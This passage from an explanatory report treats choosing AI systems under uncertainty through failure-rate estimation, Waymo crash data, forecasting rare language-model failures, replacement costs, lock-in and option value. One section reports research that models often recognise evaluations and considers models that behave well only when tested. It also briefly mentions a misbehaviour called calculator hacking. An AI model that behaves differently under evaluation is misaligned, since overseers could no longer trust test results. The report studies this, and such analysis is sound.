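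Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. The US death rate on the roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

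### What driverless cars have shown since

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. It got there with paying passengers instead of a test fleet. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
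| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles, excluding motorways. The company weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers because about 32 per cent of such crashes go unreported. It does not correct for underreporting of serious-injury crashes or those in which airbags deploy, which probably favours the human drivers. The company also does not adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow.

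These data are enough to answer the question for injuries in general, at least on surface streets in these cities. For serious injuries, the published differences imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The true rate is uncertain with so few crashes, but even the top of a 95 per cent interval would be about 85 per cent below the human benchmark. A few crashes could be missing from the count because the company lists a case as unknown if it can't obtain the police report.

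It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so only a record with no deaths could show an improvement. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

A clean record in a single city can be weak evidence of a low failure rate. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in three cities, but the rule of three gives a different upper limit on the crash rate in each, because the limit depends on how many miles were driven there.

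| City | Miles, millions | Upper bound, per million miles | Human benchmark | Chance of a clean record at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Below 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of the same clean record.

Insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent relative to recent cars with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re led the comparison, though in collaboration with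 Waymo.

The company's figures pool every software version it has used, but a buyer of a fixed design gets a single version and could count only the miles that version drove. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent, so the overall reduction could be much smaller on a motorway, which has no intersections.

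### Conservative Bayesian inference

A gamma prior specifies more than most buyers can justify. An engineer may have good reason to say that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, but no good reason to choose the exact shape of a curve. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this method keeps the rigour of Bayesian methods while reducing the risk that assessors misuse them without noticing.

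The assessor states only a partial belief, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method reports the least favourable result that any of them gives after updating on the evidence.

Suppose the buyer wants to know how confident it can be, after t clean years, that the rate is no higher than some limit B. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because a good system with the highest rate allowed gains least from a clean record. It puts the rest just above B, because a bad system barely over the limit is the one most likely to have stayed clean by luck. Bayes' rule then gives:

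confidence = θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−Bt))

If ε is 1 per cent and B is the break-even rate of 4 per cent, a buyer who starts out 90 per cent sure needs 25 clean years to reach 95 per cent confidence. A buyer who starts out 50 per cent sure needs 98 clean years, more than the rule of three requires, so a weak belief interpreted in the worst possible way can be less useful than no stated belief.

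The same approach gives a more useful answer for the mean, which decides the choice between A and B. Suppose the buyer will say only that the failure rate has an even chance of being 1 per cent or less, and then sees ten years without a failure. The highest posterior mean from any prior consistent with that judgement is 3.8 per cent, just below break-even. Anyone who accepts the judgement and the ten-year record should therefore choose A, whatever else they believe about the rate.

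The guarantee covers only the shape of the prior. The true position may be worse than the "conservative" answer if the buyer was wrong to give even odds that the failure rate is 1 per cent or less, or if failures do not occur independently at a constant rate. A buyer who cannot defend even a partial belief needs the methods for choosing without probabilities, described later.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

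Running 75 million tests on a language model is expensive, and someone has to check the answers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn from tests in which the model nearly fails. The best-known method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic.

An ordinary test runs each prompt once and records a pass or a failure. But the same prompt can produce different answers, so each prompt has its own probability p of producing a failure. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly pass a single test, yet it is closer to failing than one that fails once in a billion. The method has four steps:

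1. Estimate p for every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts than the test set contains.

With 1,000 prompts, the tester can directly observe the riskiest one in a thousand. The tester can then extend the straight line to predict how risky the riskiest one in 100,000 will be. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

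Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low. They tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, and the test prompts and later prompts always came from the same source.

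Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for such rare events but poor for a close decision. If a forecast put A's failure rate at 4 per cent a year, the true rate could easily be 0.4 or 40 per cent, which would make A's expected loss $3 million or $300 million. A forecast of 0.01 per cent would be much more useful, because even a hundredfold error would leave the rate below break-even.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) mostly shows where such forecasts go wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They divide the error into chance variation in the sample, curvature in a tail that the method treats as straight, and rare kinds of input missing from the test set. The missing inputs always lower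 the forecast. They propose training the model until its failures become easier to forecast, which a buyer of a fixed design would have to request before purchase.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate p for a given prompt with fewer samples. The method alters a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, then weights each bad answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, but it requires the model's weights, which many vendors will not share. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that works without the weights and with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the paper measures only over-long and repetitive answers to artificial prompts, and it warns against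 reading the results as rates in real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They then compared the predicted rates with the actual rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called calculator hacking, and the actual figure was 35.2.

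Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more accurate mainly where the rate had changed by half or more. This gives some support for basing a prior on the predecessor's record. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 0.003 per cent of traffic. In a system that handles a million cases a year, a failure just under that threshold would happen about 30 times a year.

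### Adjusting test results for real use

The methods above all assume that test conditions resemble those in actual use. When they do not, the buyer should widen its probability distribution for the failure rate, in a way that depends on how the conditions differ.

The failure rate in service may differ from the rate in tests if the conditions differ, and even small differences in conditions can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues used a model to reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

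The buyer can allow for this by multiplying the rate by an uncertain factor. Suppose ten clean years of testing have brought A's mean rate to 3.3 per cent, and the rate in service is equally likely to be twice or half the rate in testing. Doubling adds more than halving removes, so the mean rises by a quarter, to 4.2 per cent, and B becomes the better choice. If the rate in service is instead equally likely to be five times or a fifth of the rate in testing, the mean rises to 8.7 per cent. Errors of two to five times were typical even for OpenAI's simulation, which used real conversations, so a buyer who relies on a vendor's laboratory tests should not assume smaller errors.

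A multiplier does not cover a kind of input that never appeared in the tests. The buyer should add a separate term for it. For example, a 10 per cent chance of an input that causes 9 extra failures per 100 years adds 0.9 percentage points to the mean annual failure rate. The buyer could instead restrict the system to conditions covered by the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers do this with guards, which are separate components that keep a system within a region known to be safe.

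Correlated tests need a different correction, because they don't change the failure rate but provide less evidence about it. Suppose a vendor reports 10,000 clean tests that consist of 100 requests, each reworded 100 times. If the results within each group have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + 99ρ. With ρ at 0.1, the 10,000 tests count as about 900 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 0.03 to 0.33 per cent. If every rewording gives the same result, they count as 100 and the bound is 3 per cent. In the gamma update, the buyer makes the same correction by reducing t. If A's ten clean years came from twenty copies that processed much the same data, and counted as only two independent years, the mean would be 4.5 per cent instead of 3.3.

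Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference so that the assessor doesn't have to assume test outcomes are independent. They add a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another.

A failure rate estimated from tests is hardest to correct when the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as the more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This does not show that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues found that replaying real conversations brought test recognition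 much closer to its level in ordinary use than traditional evaluations did.

The buyer should allow for the chance that the tests reveal nothing about service, rather than just reduce t, because more tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose it puts this chance at 20 per cent and, if the tests do reveal nothing, keeps its original mean of 5 per cent. After ten clean years of testing, the 20 per cent rises to 27, because a model that always behaves well in tests was certain to pass, while an ordinary one had only a two in three chance. A's mean failure rate is then 3.8 per cent.

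Further clean tests lower the mean to about 3.1 per cent after 45 years' worth. More tests then raise it, and it is back above break-even after about 275 years' worth. By then, a record that clean is more likely to come from a model that recognises its tests than from one that almost never fails. Only a record from real use can lower the mean further.

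## Estimating the cost of replacement

The comparison also requires C, the replacement cost, which the running example has so far set at $30 million. An organisation has to estimate C from suppliers' quotations, staff time and records of its own past projects. It also has to decide which year the estimate is for, because most parts of the cost grow while a system is in service.

### The parts of the cost

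The price of the new system is the easiest part of the replacement cost to find, but the extra cost of choosing that system rises once the organisation has bought the old one. If A costs $10 million and B costs $40 million, choosing B at the start costs $30 million more than choosing A. Once the organisation has bought A, the $10 million is sunk, and moving to B costs the full $40 million. The running example treats A as free, so the extra cost of B is the same before and after the organisation acquires A.

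Integration means connecting the system to the organisation's data and its other software. The organisation also has to test B from scratch, because A's years without failure are not evidence about B. Some systems also need a regulator's approval.

The remaining parts of the replacement cost arise only once people rely on the old system. The organisation may have to pay to run both systems until staff trust the new one. It loses work while the service is interrupted. Staff who know which of the old system's answers to double-check have to learn this again for the new one. The organisation may also owe compensation to people it promised something that the old system cannot deliver.

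The table splits the $30 million into these parts and shows how they might grow. The figures are hypothetical and in millions of dollars at today's prices.

| Part | First day | Year 5 | Year 10 | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 18 | 18 | 18 | More copies |
| Integration | 5 | 7 | 9 | More software that depends on A |
| Repeated testing | 4 | 5 | 6 | More uses to test |
| Approval | 3 | 3 | 3 | More countries or regulated uses |
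| Parallel running | 0 | 1 | 2 | More work to do twice |
| Interruption | 0 | 2 | 3 | Fewer people who can work without A |
| Retraining staff | 0 | 1 | 2 | More staff who know only A |
| Compensation | 0 | 1 | 2 | More customers with promises |
| Total | 30 | 38 | 45 | |

This growth in replacement cost can trap a buyer in a bad design. Suppose the buyer chooses A and then learns that its failure rate is 9 per cent a year. In year 5, the expected loss over the remaining 15 years is $54.4 million, so paying $38 million to replace A is worthwhile. In year 10, the expected loss over the remaining ten years is $38.9 million and replacement costs $45 million, so the buyer is better off keeping A. If the cost had stayed at $30 million, replacement would still have been worthwhile.

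Each copy needs its own hardware and installation, but the organisation designs the integration, runs the tests and obtains approval only once. If the $30 million covers 100 copies, $12 million of it is for the one-time work and each copy adds $0.18 million. Replacing 1,000 copies would then cost $192 million, but the cost per copy would fall from $0.30 million to $0.19 million. If each failure of a copy loses $0.5 million, the failure rate at which replacement breaks even falls from 4 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

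### Changing the model behind an application

Software migration is at the cheap end of the range, and most of its cost is integration and testing. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, moved its product from one OpenAI model to another. The product turns plain-English questions into database queries, and each question triggers an average of 33 calls to a language model.

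Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but in April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut that model down too. Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1.

With each new model, Tursio could keep its prompts, the written instructions sent with each question, or rewrite them. With the old prompts, the product passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models sometimes invented database column names. GPT-4.1 often left out the sorting implied by a phrase such as "over time", because it followed instructions more literally. GPT-4.5-preview also returned answers in formats that Tursio's software could not read. After staff rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, the product passed every test on GPT-4.1.

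Fixing a failure rate of 2 or 3 per cent on tests can take more work than one might expect. Tursio's staff had to find out which cases failed, and the old test suite covered only existing work, so Tursio built a set of 110 questions from hundreds of real workloads, including ones that had failed before. Writing the questions took time because staff had to know each customer's data, and they still had to check the questions by hand.

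By the rule of three, a product that passes all 110 questions could still fail on up to 2.7 per cent of similar questions. The true limit is higher because Tursio's procedure is to revise the prompts until every question passes, so the questions are no longer an independent test. An organisation can avoid this by holding back some questions until the prompts are final.

The cost of replacement also recurs. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products built on language models, which has to move the affected products to a new model about once a year. Testing every candidate by hand in the time available would be too expensive. Comparing models fairly is also difficult, since a new model may do badly only because the prompt was written for the old one. According to trackers cited in *When the Model Retires* (2026), models now last 6 to 12 months,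 down from 18 to 24 months.

If one such migration costs $1 million and the organisation needs one every year for 20 years, their total cost has a present value of about $15 million, half the price difference between A and B. An organisation that compares a rented model with a fixed design should include this cost, even though each migration is cheap.

### When a regulator has to approve the change

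Replacing the model in a medical device also adds the cost of regulatory approval. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Hospitals keep using the old version while the manufacturer prepares the submission and waits for a decision.

Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers agree with the FDA on some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe in the plan the changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop, test and release each one, and assess the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it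 follows the plan.

Such a plan could help with the medical imaging system that made more errors at a second hospital. The manufacturer could say in advance that it will retrain the model on new patients' scans and release the new version only if it is at least as accurate as the old one for every patient group. The plan would not let the manufacturer use the device for a different medical purpose. It is also unlikely to cover a switch to a very different model, because the manufacturer would have to specify tests for a model it has not yet chosen.

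Suppose a plan costs $1 million to prepare and reduces the cost of a covered change from $4 million to $0.5 million. Each change then saves $3.5 million, so the plan pays for itself if the chance of needing such a change is above about 29 per cent. A hospital should ask to see the plan before buying the device and still budget for its own tests after each change.

### Tesla's Hardware 3

Replacing hardware is harder because someone has to reach every unit. Tesla committed to Hardware 3, a computer it built into its cars from early 2019 to early 2023, before it knew how much computing power its self-driving software would need.

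In April 2019, Tesla announced that the computer "will enable full-self driving via future over-the-air software updates" (Tesla, 2019). Later that month, chief executive Elon Musk said that every Tesla then in production had the technology to drive without human intervention, according to *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019). Tesla sold the software separately as Full Self-Driving (FSD) for up to $15,000 (Quartz, 2026).

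There were reasons to doubt the claim. Tesla had already said in October 2016 that its new cars had all the hardware they needed. When their computer proved inadequate, the company gave FSD buyers Hardware 3 for free. Musk also knew that retrofits could be expensive. He said in a 2016 tweet that fitting self-driving hardware to Tesla's earlier cars would cost more than buying a new car (quoted in Morris, 2016, *Tesla Probably Won't Offer Autonomy Upgrades for Existing Vehicles*).

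Tesla took years to say clearly that Hardware 3 was inadequate. In January 2025, a shareholder asked whether the computer would need an upgrade. According to the transcript in Fortune (2025), finance chief Vaibhav Taneja answered that Tesla had not given up on Hardware 3. Musk then said the "honest answer" was that Tesla would have to replace the computer for everyone who had bought FSD. He called this "painful and difficult" and added that he was glad few people had bought the package. Yet in October 2025, according to Quartz, Taneja still told investors that Tesla had "not completely given up".

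In April 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 could not drive without supervision because it has one eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4 (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a processor can fetch data, including the model's weights. The cars would need new cameras as well as a new computer. Because Tesla's service centres would do this work too slowly, Musk proposed small factories in major cities. FSD buyers could instead trade in their car at a discount for one with newer hardware.

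Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, promised owners a reduced version of the current software by the end of June 2026. Engineers make such a version by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The reduced version could bring newer features to the old computer, but not unsupervised driving.

Tesla has not said how many cars the problem affects. UA.News' *Musk backs discount for Tesla owners transferring driver-assistance package* (2026) attributes the usual figure of about four million to an estimate by the news site Electrek. Quartz attributes it to Musk, but he gave no number in his answer about Hardware 3 on the April call.

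The cost depends heavily on which owners Tesla compensates. In April 2026, it had nearly 1.3 million paying FSD customers, but that count included monthly subscribers and all types of hardware, so probably far fewer were Hardware 3 owners who had bought the package outright. At a hypothetical $2,000 a car, converting four million cars would cost $8 billion, while converting only those of paying customers would cost less than $2.6 billion. In 2025 Musk promised new computers only to FSD buyers, but in April 2026 he said it would make sense over time to convert every car.

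Tesla gave no further details for months. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on the October 2026 call, the company passed over the fifth most popular shareholder question, about when owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free, but answered others that ranked lower.

At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, an owner asked whether people who had paid for FSD could transfer it to a new car and get a discount for waiting. Musk answered "Yes", according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), but did not say how large the discount would be, when it would start or who would qualify. He also blamed Hardware 3's low memory bandwidth on a bug in a part of the chip designed by another company. He had expected Hardware 4 to have three times as much bandwidth, not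 eight times.

A transfer moves much of the replacement cost from Tesla to the owner, who has to buy another car to benefit. An organisation that installs a supplier's hardware should therefore find out before signing who pays if the hardware proves inadequate. A promise that future software will work on the hardware is worth little unless the contract also specifies what the supplier owes, and by when, if it does not.

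Delay raised the replacement cost while Tesla was still selling the cars. If it sold four million at a steady pace over four years, admitting the problem halfway through would have left only two million to convert. Since production ended, delay has lowered the cost, because Tesla doesn't have to convert cars that owners scrap or trade in, but owners still lose the years of use they paid for.

### Taalas and the benefits of a fixed model

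Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, makes chips with an AI model's weights permanently built into their circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. An ordinary AI chip fetches weights from separate memory, and the speed of that memory limits how fast the model can run, as in Tesla's Hardware 3. The HC1 mostly avoids this limit because each weight is already where the chip uses it.

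Taalas's founder, Bajic, says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company's chip produces 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user. He says this is nearly ten times the speed of the best alternative, and that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas measured its own performance, and the size of the gain depends on what the chip is compared with. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports a company claim of 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 chip.

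The buyer gives up some quality as well as flexibility. Taalas stored the model's weights at low precision, in 3 or 6 bits each, to fit the model on the chip. Bajic says this makes its answers somewhat worse. He also says the model is "clearly not on the leading edge". Taalas plans to use a more standard 4-bit format in its second generation of chips.

Customers can still change how much text the model considers at once, and they can add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. If one layer has a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter might add two thin tables, P with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and Q with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so that the layer uses W + PQ. P and Q together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W.

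An adapter of this kind can teach the model a format or a narrow task, and perhaps correct a particular kind of error, but a buyer should not count on it to make a small model much more capable. It also requires new tests because it changes the model's behaviour.

Any larger change requires a new chip. Taalas says only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, and it can turn a new model into hardware in about two months. If so, a new chip should cost much less than one designed from scratch. But the two months do not include the customer's testing, approval and installation, which for a hospital could take far longer than making the chip.

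A fixed chip pays for itself if the customer keeps it long enough. Suppose it saves $2 million a year in running costs compared with a programmable system, but each change of model costs $5 million more. The chip is then cheaper only if the customer keeps each model for more than two and a half years. A company that reads standard forms might keep a model that long. A company that switches to the best available model every year would lose $3 million a year.

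Owning the chip also gives some protection from forced changes, because no supplier can retire a model that runs on the owner's hardware. Customers of Taalas's online service do not have this protection.

On 6 August 2026, the chipmaker AMD announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas for an undisclosed sum. AMD wants Taalas's chips to work alongside its own programmable processors. A customer could then run stable tasks on fixed chips and keep the rest on hardware that can take a new model. But the customer would depend on AMD's plans for its next chip, and a supplier can raise C by changing its plans, even if the installed system stays the same.

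### Lock-in

Other buyers' choices can also make replacement more expensive. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan explains how light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling, came to dominate nuclear power. The US Navy chose the design for its submarines and paid for much of the early development. When electricity companies began to order reactors, manufacturers had more experience with light-water reactors than with any other design.

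Each new plant added to this lead, as engineers learned to build light-water reactors more cheaply and buyers became surer of what they would get. Britain and France had developed gas-cooled reactors and Canada a heavy-water design, but by the time these were ready to compete widely, light water was entrenched. Cowan argues that it won even though it may not have been the best design for power stations.

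That last claim is hard to test, because the other designs never received as much investment or experience. The mechanism matters to an AI buyer whether or not the claim is true. If most organisations choose design A, then B will have fewer trained engineers, fewer compatible tools and a shorter service record. B's price may also rise if its manufacturer sells too few to cover development costs. By the time A's failures are well known, B may be harder to adopt. This is part of what David Collingridge described as the dilemma of controlling technology.

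When a buyer is locked in to a single supplier, the cost of switching can raise the price it pays even if it never switches. Suppose a tax office's contract is ending, a rival offers the same service for $20 million, and moving to the rival would cost another $10 million. The current supplier can then charge almost $30 million and still be the cheaper choice.

Governments are especially exposed to lock-in because they often sign long contracts, must hold a formal competition before changing supplier, and cannot stop collecting taxes while they switch. In *Against lock-in* (2013), the European Commission estimated that public bodies could save €1.1 billion a year by using open standards when buying computer systems. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when buying AI, including through contract terms on moving data,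 passing on knowledge and making prices clear.

A buyer can compare the price of exit terms with their expected benefit. If a right to export all data and get help with the handover costs $1 million and would cut the cost of leaving by $5 million, it is worth buying if the chance of leaving is above 20 per cent. It is worth more if it also leads the current supplier to lower its price. The buyer should also own its test questions and failure records, since it will need them to judge a new system.

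### A range of costs for a given year

A supplier can quote a price for B, but the cost of integration and interruption depends on problems that nobody has found yet. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 IT projects. The average overrun was 27 per cent, but one project in six overran by an average of 200 per cent.

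If the whole $30 million replacement cost in the running example were subject to such overruns, its mean would be $38.1 million. A would then be the better choice, because its expected loss is slightly lower, at $37.6 million. But if the supplier guarantees the $18 million price of the new system, only the other $12 million can overrun. The mean is then $33.2 million and B remains the better choice, although there is a one in six chance that replacement will cost about $54 million. The buyer should separate guaranteed prices from estimated costs.

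The average cost of replacing a system in a later year can be lower than what the buyer would actually pay. A buyer who starts with A will replace it only if it fails often, and other owners of A will probably want to replace theirs at the same time. Suppliers may then raise their prices, and the engineers who install B will be busy. The buyer should estimate the cost of replacement under those conditions.

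The changeover also takes time, during which A can keep failing. If A fails at a rate of 9 per cent a year, replacing it in year 5 would save $16.4 million if the replacement cost $38 million and happened at once. If high demand raised the cost to $50 million, the saving would fall to $4.4 million. If the changeover also took two years, A's failures in that time would add about $9 million to the expected cost, so the buyer would do better to keep A.

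An estimate of C should state the year of replacement, the range of costs with rough probabilities, and how long the changeover would take. For year 5, the buyer might write that replacement will probably cost about $38 million and take a year, with a one in six chance that it will cost more than $60 million and take three years. The buyer can narrow the range by asking for a guaranteed price, or by moving one site to B and recording what that costs.

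## Choosing whether to commit now, run a pilot or wait

Design A's expected loss of $37.6 million assumes the buyer keeps A for all 20 years, so the figure changes if the buyer can replace A later. Suppose the buyer learns A's true failure rate after using it for two years and can then switch to B for $30 million.

If the rate is 1 per cent, the buyer keeps A and its expected loss is still $7.5 million. If the rate is 9 per cent, the buyer should expect to lose $8.7 million in the first two years. It then buys B for $30 million, or $28.3 million in present value. The total is $37.0 million, compared with $67.7 million if it had to keep A. Since the two rates are equally likely, starting with A has an expected cost of $22.3 million. This is less than the $30 million for B, so the buyer should start with A if it can switch later, even though it should choose B if the choice is permanent.

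The $15.3 million fall from $37.6 million to $22.3 million is option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. The buyer gains only $7.7 million overall, because without the option it would have chosen B at $30 million.

A buyer that starts with B has no similar option, because it cannot get the $30 million back if it later learns that A would have failed only once a century.

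### How fast the buyer has to learn

Starting with A is still the better choice as long as replacing it in year 2 costs less than about $46 million. If the replacement cost stays at $30 million, the buyer has about seven years to learn the failure rate. If the cost grows to $38 million by year 5, as in the previous section, the buyer has a little less than five years.

A buyer with only one installation would learn too slowly. Even at a failure rate of 9 per cent, a single system has an 84 per cent chance of running for two years without a failure. After two failure-free years, A's mean failure rate is 4.7 per cent, still above the break-even rate of 4.3 per cent for the remaining 18 years. The buyer would therefore switch to B whether or not A had failed, and would have done better to buy B at the start. Keeping A until its first failure, then switching if enough of the service life remained,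 has an expected cost of about $31.5 million, still more than B's.

With 100 copies of A, each causing a $0.5 million loss when it fails, the buyer should see about 2 failures in two years at the low rate and about 18 at the high rate. The buyer could tell the two rates apart with little risk of error, unless the copies tend to fail together. The $22.3 million figure therefore applies to a buyer with many copies, or to one whose uncertainty depends on a question that two years of service will settle.

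### The origin of option value

The idea comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a wilderness when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Development can be postponed but not undone, so the prospect of learning that value adds to the case for leaving the land alone for now. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Both results hold even for a decision-maker who cares only about expected value.

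The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The $15.3 million in the example includes more than this. If the buyer could replace A after two years but learned nothing in the meantime, it would switch to B, which is better on average, and its expected cost would be $33.1 million. Being able to switch without learning is therefore worth $4.5 million to a buyer who otherwise had to keep A. The other $10.9 million comes from learning.

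In the wilderness case, the cautious choice also keeps options open. In the running example, the cautious choice and the flexible choice are different. Spending $30 million on B is irreversible, so the flexible choice is A, the design that may fail. This holds only because A's failures are repairable. If a failure could leave the buyer with nothing to replace, starting with A would be the choice that closes off options.

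### What information is worth

A buyer can also try to learn the failure rate before it chooses. Suppose the choice between A and B is permanent. A buyer who knew the rate would choose A if it was 1 per cent and B if it was 9 per cent. Its expected cost would be the average of $7.5 million and $30 million, or $18.8 million. Without knowing the rate, it would choose B and pay $30 million. Knowing the rate is therefore worth $11.2 million, which is the most that any test of A can be worth.

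Real pilots can be wrong, so suppose a pilot identifies the correct rate 80 per cent of the time, whether that rate is low or high. If the pilot indicates the low rate, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rate is high. A's expected loss is then 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 67.7, or about $19.6 million, so the buyer chooses A. If the pilot indicates the high rate, A's expected loss is $55.6 million, so the buyer chooses B for $30 million. The two results are equally likely, so the expected cost is $24.8 million and the pilot is worth $5.2 million.

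| How often the pilot is right | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|
| 60% | Nothing |
| 70% | $2.2m |
| 80% | $5.2m |
| 90% | $8.2m |
| 100% | $11.2m |

The evidence from a pilot that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing here, because the buyer would choose B whatever the result. Even if the pilot pointed to the low rate, A's expected loss would still be $31.6 million, which is more than B's. In this example, a pilot has to be right more than about 63 per cent of the time before it can change the choice.

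For the same reason, a pilot may be worthless to a buyer who is already fairly sure of the rate. Suppose the buyer puts the chance of the high rate at only 5 per cent. If a pilot that is 80 per cent accurate then points to the high rate, the chance rises to 17 per cent and A is still cheaper. This pilot is worth running only if the buyer initially puts the chance of the high rate between about 13 and 70 per cent.

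A pilot needs about 20 years of combined exposure to reach 80 per cent accuracy, for example 40 copies running for six months. If the buyer infers the high rate from any failure and the low rate from none, it will be right 82 per cent of the time when the rate is low and 83 per cent when it is high. Staff would have to check A's output before anyone acted on it, so that failures during the pilot do little harm. The pilot also needs the same mix of cases as normal service. If it covers only the easiest site, its real accuracy may well be below 63 per cent.

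The buyer should compare the pilot's value with its full cost, including the savings lost to any delay. If the new system will save $10 million a year, delaying it six months for a pilot loses about $5 million in savings, almost as much as the pilot is worth.

Being able to replace A later also makes a pilot less valuable. If the buyer will learn the rate after two years anyway and can then switch for $30 million, the same pilot lowers the buyer's expected cost only from $22.3 million to $21.7 million. Perfect information at the start would be worth $3.5 million instead of $11.2 million. Pilots are therefore most useful before commitments that are hard to undo. A team choosing a model that it can swap within a week should usually start using one without a pilot.

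### The rule for investing under continuing uncertainty

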